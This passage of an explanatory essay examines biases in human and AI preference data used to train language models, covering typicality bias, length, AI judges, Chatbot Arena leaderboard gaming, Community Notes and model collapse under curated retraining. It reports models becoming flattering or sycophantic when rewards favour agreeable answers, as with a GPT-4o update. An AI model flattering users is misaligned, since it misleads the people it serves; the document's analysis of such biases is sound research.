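If α equals β, an answer that was three times as likely as an equally good alternative becomes nine times as likely. The model settles on its most conventional answers even though nobody asked for less variety. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't solve this, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' preference for conventional answers. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that models don't inevitably lose variety, and that some models' output varies more than the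 human text it is meant to match.

Typicality bias could give AI-generated text an advantage over human text of equal merit, because language models generate text that has a high probability under such models. This may be one reason readers in blind comparisons often choose the AI version. The HelpSteer test is only indirect evidence for this advantage, since both answers in each pair come from AI.

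The evidence on flattery is more mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that agreeable answers had a 23-point lead on the voting site Chatbot Arena when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships. Ignoring ties, that lead equals a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.47. With β at 0.1, ideal training would make the agreeable answer more than 100 times as likely. But annotators for the Community Alignment dataset showed no such preference.

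### Do AI judges prefer AI text?

AI models do some of the rating, and their judgements can differ from people's. *Too Good to Be Real?* had four models rank 3,600 answers, four to each question, sampled from 1.17 million on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese question site Zhihu. It compared their rankings with rankings by user votes, made only among answers to the same question because answers to popular questions get more votes. The average correlation between the two ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude, where guessing would give 0 and perfect agreement would give 1.

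The models also misjudged what voters like. When asked to write answers that would get more engagement, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. But real answers with more votes had more emotion and more memorable phrasing, and slightly less explicit reasoning. A developer who wanted well-reasoned answers might still trust the models over the voters.

People who compared answers directly favored the AI answers more often. In 134 comparisons, 100 annotators saw an AI answer next to a real one from the same engagement level and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the AI answer 60.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 68%), although they judged the real answer more human in 93% of the comparisons. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.42, almost the same as for GPT-4's Facebook posts in the experiment by Aldous and colleagues. People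 may value completeness more when they read two answers side by side than when they scroll.

*Too Good to Be Real?* cites earlier research in which AI judges favoured their own output. In the advert experiment in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, an AI model similarly gave higher marks to adverts that people had made with AI than to those made without it, although the public clicked on both about equally often. But similar click-through rates or engagement levels don't guarantee that two texts are equally good, so an AI judge might be recognising better writing. A cleaner test would use questions with checkable answers, pair correct human answers with correct AI answers of the same length, and compare the judge's scores.

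That test is most important for reward models, because developers usually train them on comparisons in which AI wrote both answers. The models therefore have to extrapolate when they score human writing. Those scores could be too high or too low, and ordinary tests that compare one AI answer with another wouldn't reveal the bias.

### Adjusting for style, or asking experts

The usual correction for surface features is style-controlled scoring, which Chatbot Arena applies to its rankings. It adds measurable features to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, this becomes

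$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(q_A - q_B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)]}}$$

where $q$ is a model's quality, $\ell$ is the length of its answer and γ is the bonus that voters give to each unit of length. Many votes on answers of different lengths make it possible to estimate γ and $q$ together, and the ranking then uses $q$ alone. In the example above, the method would estimate a bonus of 0.3 per 100 words, remove it and put the short answer back in front.

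If longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some of the credit for that information as well as the credit for padding. The LinkedIn data also left open whether the length of long, AI-heavy posts reflects useful information or padding. The correction covers only the features that somebody thought to count, and flattery is harder to count than headings. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, controlling for length brought DeepSeek's answers closer to the real ones but left part of the difference.

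Correcting a leaderboard changes only how people rank models. To change what models learn, developers have to build the correction into the reward, as Meta did with its length penalty.

Expert raters may be less swayed by polish than other people are. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers liked chatbots' default style less than ordinary readers did, at least until the AI had been trained on real authors' books. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed that the flattering GPT-4o update seemed off, while the users in its trial did not.

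Hiring experts doesn't guarantee expert judgement. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox worked for Mercor, which told him it hires people for their "expertise and judgement" and removes anyone it catches using AI. Expertise can also be lost when developers combine the labels. If three of five specialists prefer A and the dataset records only the majority's choice, the result looks the same as a unanimous one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites evidence that models then learn to be equally decisive whether or not people agreed. Keeping every vote would avoid this with little extra effort.

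### What a Reddit vote measures

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its labels from the votes of Reddit users, who did not agree to act as raters. Because earlier comments have more time to collect votes, the dataset counts one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still scored higher.

The rule is sensible, but because the preferred comment in every pair is the later one, anything typical of late comments becomes associated with winning. Late commenters can, for instance, correct what others wrote or mention points that earlier answers missed. A reward model might learn to score wording typical of such comments higher even in a chatbot's reply, where there is no earlier answer to correct.

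The rule also doesn't change what people were voting on. A joke can get more votes than a correct explanation because readers came to be amused, and a comment that reaches the top of the page gets more votes because more people see it. Votes also reflect the tastes and assumptions of a particular forum's members, which outsiders may not share. Detectors find very little AI text in Reddit replies, so for now these votes are more likely to pass on Reddit users' preferences than any engagement advantage of AI.

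Whether such votes make good labels depends on what the developer wants. The finding that real votes correlate with emotion and vivid expression should concern anyone building a medical chatbot, but might be welcome to someone building a storyteller. Developers could check the labels by asking people to judge a sample of the same comments for the intended purpose, without seeing scores or names. The share of labels those people reversed would be a direct estimate of the error.

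### Voting on chatbots

Visitors to Chatbot Arena intend to compare answers, but they choose their own questions, can vote quickly and don't have to rely on the answer they choose. AI companies also care a great deal about their leaderboard rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few of them could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

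Choosing the highest-scoring of 27 versions inflates its score even if nobody learns anything about what voters want. If all 27 are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such rankings, 20 extra points correspond to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%. This inflation is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. If the versions really differ, the company also learns which style the site's voters prefer and can move further toward it with repeated tests.

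Access to the votes is another advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In its experiments, training on even limited amounts of such data raised performance on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, by up to 112%. The paper concludes that companies are overfitting to the site, meaning that their models improve more at winning its contests than they do in general. Some of the gain may carry over to other uses, because the questions come from real people, but a higher rank on the site isn't evidence that it does.

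Researchers can study the Arena, but the leading labs publish very little of their preference data. Outsiders don't know how much weight each lab gives to paid raters, user reactions or AI judges, or which corrections it applies. Cox had to rely on leaked documents to learn what OpenAI's reviewers look for. The measurements of bias toward length, typicality and flattery described here come from public datasets, public votes and experiments on models that outsiders can test. They show that the biases exist, but nobody outside the labs can say how large they are in the data behind the strongest models.

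### Ratings that require agreement across camps

Most rating systems count votes, so the largest group wins. If 60 raters lean one way politically and 40 lean the other, the 60 can outvote the 40. Community Notes, the correction system on X, instead selects notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

| | Helpful, according to the 60 | Helpful, according to the 40 | Helpful, all raters | Average of the two camps |
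|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 5% | 59% | 50% |
| Note B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A simple count favours note A, which one camp loves and the other rejects. Community Notes would favour note B. Its algorithm doesn't ask about anyone's politics but works out from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. In simplified form, it predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + b_u + b_n + f_u f_n$$

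Here μ is the average rating, $b_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $f_u f_n$ is how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $b_n$, is the note's appeal after accounting for viewpoint, and X shows a note widely only if $b_n$ is high enough.

The same idea could correct some biases in preference data. If one group of raters likes flattery and another dislikes it, flattery would no longer raise an answer's score. But nearly all raters may prefer longer answers or familiar wording, and looking for agreement between groups can't remove a bias they all share. The method also needs people who rate many of the same items, but preference datasets often have only a few raters for each pair.

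AI models now write some Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which both people and AI can write notes, only people rate them, and the ratings are used as feedback to train the AI writers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have made the system faster and increased the number of helpful notes.

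A separate field test, reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), was less favourable on speed. An AI writer's successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to earn helpful status, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes. Only 13% of the AI's notes earned that status, compared with 18% of human notes, but fewer were rated unhelpful (1.1% compared with 4.1%). The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which makes either verdict less likely. Among notes that did receive a verdict, 92% of the AI's were rated helpful, compared with 81% of human notes.

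The AI's success rate was also higher than that of 85% of individual human writers, even though the average human note did better. This can happen if a small number of skilled people write a large share of the notes. These results don't show what happens after many rounds of training on the ratings. A model rewarded for broad agreement might learn to write more accurate notes, or to write notes only on posts that hardly anyone would defend.

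## What happens when curated output is used for training again and again

If each model's most popular posts enter the training data of the next model, a bias too small to matter in one round could grow large over many. Nobody has followed this loop through several generations of commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and small experiments.

### Training on everything a model writes

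The earliest warnings concerned training on model output in general, whether or not people had selected it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) described model collapse, in which models get worse as each one learns from its predecessor's output. Models lose rare content in early collapse, and by late collapse their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

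Chance alone can remove rare content. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 uses a regional expression, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the successor can't learn it. The losses add up over repeated rounds because content that has disappeared can't come back.

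Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they trained each model only on the previous model's text, the models got clearly worse at predicting the real articles. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

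Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new data usually joins old data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models on simple stories and generated a new set of stories in each round. Errors rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept both. In a simplified linear model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every round, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one, whereas with accumulation round $i$ adds about $1/i^2$ as much as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. With generated faces, errors still rose slowly even when the old data was kept, and details such as glasses disappeared.

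Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They consider the catastrophic versions unlikely, because AI companies accumulate data, keep improving their filters and hold plenty of text from before chatbots. They still expect some rare content to disappear.

### Training on what people choose

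These experiments fed back whatever the model produced. In practice, an author may ask a chatbot for several drafts and post only one, and readers' reactions then affect which posts spread. Unlike random losses, these choices push the next model in a particular direction.

Ferbach and colleagues describe one round of this process in three steps. The current model produces $K$ outputs, a person keeps one, and the next model learns to imitate the outputs that people kept. The choice follows the Luce rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options:

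$$P(\text{keep } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

An output $x$ can appear in any of the $K$ positions, each time with probability $p_t(x)$, and must then beat $K-1$ rivals. If the next model reproduces the kept outputs perfectly, the new probability is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

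where the average is over rivals drawn from the same model. With $K = 2$, the multiplier is twice the output's chance of beating a random rival, so an output that wins 60% of its contests becomes 1.2 times as common. The multiplier can never exceed $K$, which means that choosing among more drafts allows faster change.

When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ideal RLHF gives the same factor when its penalty weight β is $1/t$, so ten rounds are equivalent to a β of 0.1, which turns a three-to-one preference into near-certainty. Developers who use RLHF choose the penalty and can stop when the model drifts too far, whereas in repeated curation the equivalent penalty weakens every round without anyone choosing it.

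Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is an output's reward, keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, and that the guaranteed rise is larger when they differ more. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to each other, so some variety could survive in theory, but exact ties must be rare among real posts.

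In their paper, $r$ is whatever explains people's choices, even though the title refers to optimising human preferences. If likes determine which posts are kept, $r$ measures the ability to attract likes. If someone enlarges a Midjourney picture to laugh at a hand with six fingers, the dataset counts that as a preference for the picture. The people choosing may also be unusual. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics image datasets came mostly from people in Western, educated and rich societies.

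Curation can also change features that nobody meant to select. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. In each round, they favoured the generated pictures that a classifier recognised with most confidence, regardless of class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated pictures became increasingly unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of each round's data, the shares stayed roughly equal, and average confidence still rose before levelling off. A feature that is only correlated with engagement, such as the length of a LinkedIn post, could spread in the same way.

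### A worked example with two types of post

Suppose a model writes engaging posts and plain posts in equal numbers. People see two at a time and keep one. If the two are of different types, they keep the engaging one 60% of the time. With $p$ as the engaging share, both posts are engaging with probability $p^2$ and they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the next share is

$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

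The share of output that fits the majority's preference rises from 50% to 55%, 60% and 65% in the first three rounds, reaches 89% after ten and continues towards 100%. Eventually nearly everything the model writes fits that preference, even though two in five people don't share it.

If half of each round is reference data, which comes from outside the loop, and that data contains equal numbers of both types, the engaging share instead settles at about 55%. The table shows where the share settles with other amounts of reference data. The last column uses a weaker preference of 54%, or odds of 1.16 to 1, which is the full same-author advantage that Wu and colleagues estimated on LinkedIn.

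| Reference data in each round | Engaging post kept 60% of the time | Engaging post kept 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98% | 94% |
| 10% | 79% | 65% |
| 50% | 55% | 52% |

Without reference data, plain posts eventually disappear, and the strength of the preference affects only how fast. Even a little reference data keeps some of them, and the strength of the preference then also affects how many remain. However, 1% reference data is too little to prevent most of the shift away from plain posts.

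Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far a model can drift from its reference data, provided that curated output makes up less than $1/K$ of the data in each round, where $K$ is the number of outputs people choose among. This threshold is half of the data if people choose between two outputs and a quarter if they choose among four, as on Midjourney. The condition is stricter than necessary in the two-post example, where the share stays well below 100% even when curated posts make up 90% of the data. They also prove that the average reward stays above its level in the reference data, so people's choices still have an effect.

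### Choices made in bad faith

Some people's choices may not reflect their preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a company that recruits people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform to make the rival's next model worse.

The effect depends on the covariance between genuine and malicious rewards, that is, whether genuine and malicious users tend to favour the same outputs. The average reward for genuine users keeps rising if they do, but may fall if the two groups favour opposite outputs. In the two-post example, malicious users who always keep the plain post reverse the trend once they make up more than a sixth of those choosing. At exactly a sixth, the 60% of genuine users who keep the other post make up half of everyone choosing, because 60% of five sixths is 50%.

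In experiments with CIFAR-10 images, changing a fifth of the preference labels made the model produce mostly the classes that genuine users liked least, when the changes were chosen to do the most damage. Random changes did less harm, though their effect varied from run to run. Accounts that sell likes could also distort preference data without meaning to damage a model. If they promote whatever their customers post, their likes have little connection with what readers enjoy.

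Mixing in real images moved the model's output back towards the real proportions but did not restore the genuine users' favourites. Wei and Zhang count this as a failure because they want to satisfy those users. A developer who worries that genuine users reward the wrong things might welcome the result.

Several models can also learn from one another's output. This is closer to the real web, where posts written with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear side by side. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies this case, and a later paper by some of the same researchers summarises its finding that interaction between models can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of people's choices.

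### When preferences follow the model

All of these results except the summary's wider comparisons assume that genuine users' tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop that assumption. They represent people's preferences as a list of weights $w$ on features such as topic or style. After each round, the weights move a fraction $b$ of the way towards the average features of the new model's output, $\bar\varphi$:

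$$w_{t+1} = (1-b)\,w_t + b\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

Preference drift means that people come to like what they see more often. If tastes are fixed, the most popular type of content comes to dominate whatever the model's initial output. With drift and no reference data, Wei and colleagues prove that any type can dominate if it begins with a large enough lead in both the model's output and people's preferences.

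In a variation on the two-post example, people have no lasting preference between types A and B, and keep an A post over a B post with a probability equal to A's current share. If A starts at 55%, its share rises to 57%, 61% and 66% over the next three rounds, and eventually to 100%. If A starts at 45%, it eventually disappears. When a tenth of each round is evenly split reference data, A's share ends at 94% or 6%, depending on which type started ahead. When reference data makes up at least a third of each round, A's share returns to 50% from any starting point.

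Wei and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model. A single stable outcome is guaranteed if $\eta$, the share of curated output in each round, satisfies

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$$

The constants limit how strongly a small change in the model's output ($L_p$) or in people's preferences ($L_w$) can affect the next round. Both depend on how sharply people choose. At a sharpness of 1, people choose decisively but not extremely, keeping the best possible match to their preferences over the worst about 88% of the time. $L_p$ is then about 139 and $L_w$ about 109, so curated output must stay below 0.3% of the data. If preferences never changed, the limit would be 0.7%.

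Meeting this condition would require reference data to make up 99.7% of every round, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Wei and colleagues call its constants worst-case. In their main experiments, they used a sharpness of 5, at which the formula allows about one curated example in ten billion. They trained with 10% curated output, and the class shares still stayed close to equal for all 20 rounds.

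Those experiments provide little evidence about drift itself. In the runs without reference data, a model whose users initially liked only aeroplanes produced more than 95% aeroplanes by round 20, while one whose users liked only cats moved towards cats. Strong fixed preferences would have had the same effect, as Ferbach and colleagues had already found with aeroplanes. Preferences also moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds they kept about 82% of their original weight. The runs with 90% real images ended up alike mainly because they shared most of their data, and their users' tastes had not had time to converge.

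The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. When an even mix of real images made up half of the data, ships still fell to 5.9%. A mix weighted towards the threatened classes kept all four above 8%, even though it made up only a third of the data. Developers could use this approach to protect minority languages or unusual writing styles, but they would have to know in advance which ones were at risk.

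### Does exposure to AI change people?

The clearest evidence of change is in vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed unscripted speech in 824,634 podcast episodes, where people can't paste in a chatbot's words. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected from this comparison.

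Use of "delve" later fell to 15% below the expected level, as a new model replaced the old one and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words typical of AI writing, including "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than expected. People can therefore move away from an AI model's wording once they notice it, whereas in Wei and colleagues' main model, preferences can move only towards the AI's output.

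Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", without drawing attention to the choice. After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. This shows that the chatbot's wording affected their preferences, though only over minutes and for words few people feel strongly about.

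Writing with a biased AI assistant can also shift people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that argued for one side, and it influenced what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so an ordinary one may have less effect.

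Two recent studies come closer to measuring a preference for AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, some of whom used chatbots designed to seek a relationship with them. Over four weeks, users' desire to continue and their liking of the experience diverged, and they gained no measurable benefit in psychological or social health.

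If the same happened with posts, clicks could keep rising after enjoyment had stopped, and a model trained on those clicks would learn from people's urge to click rather than their enjoyment. But talking to a companion chatbot is very different from scrolling past career advice. None of these studies tested whether reading AI-written posts makes people like similar posts more, a change in preference that the social media argument depends on.

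Exposure to AI could also change the reference data. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 86 student essays from 2021, along with an expert's comments, and asked for revisions. The students' own revisions had made small changes in many directions, while the AI revisions made larger changes, mostly in one shared direction, and left the essays unlike any of the human ones. The models changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar.

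The same paper reports a writing experiment with 100 people, in which heavy AI use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. This is weaker evidence because participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. The two results suggest that newly collected "human" text may already carry some of a model's habits, though neither shows a change in taste. If so, that text would do less than text from before 2022 to keep the next model from drifting.

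### From small experiments to large models

The experiments on curated training differ greatly from how companies build large models. Ferbach and colleagues, Wei and Zhang, and Wei and colleagues all relied mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ten kinds of object, and used a classifier in place of human preferences. Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on news stories in four categories. Counting how many generated pictures show each kind of object is a reasonable way to detect collapse, but it can't show whether a model has become more flattering or less accurate.

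The experiments also repeatedly retrained a model on its own latest output. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no frontier model trained this way. Developers usually train each large model from scratch on a collection that includes decades of older text, so one generation of popular posts is a small part of the training data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of recent web pages contain AI text, but nobody knows how much of that text spread because people liked it.

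Developers choose their training data, and they can remove some AI text with detectors or give more weight to older sources. Outsiders can't check how much they do this. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, says that most companies don't disclose how much synthetic text they exclude, and that the evidence on whether recent models have become more uniform is mixed.

Deliberate selection can also create a loop inside a company. A developer might generate a hundred answers to each question, keep the one that a reward model scores highest and train the next model on the selected answers. In Ferbach and colleagues' terms, $K$ is then 100 and selection depends on the reward model's scores, so the model could change much faster than it would through posts on LinkedIn. If the reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, flattery will become more common. If the developer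 instead keeps only answers that pass a reliable test, such as a computer check of a proof, the same process makes correct answers more common.
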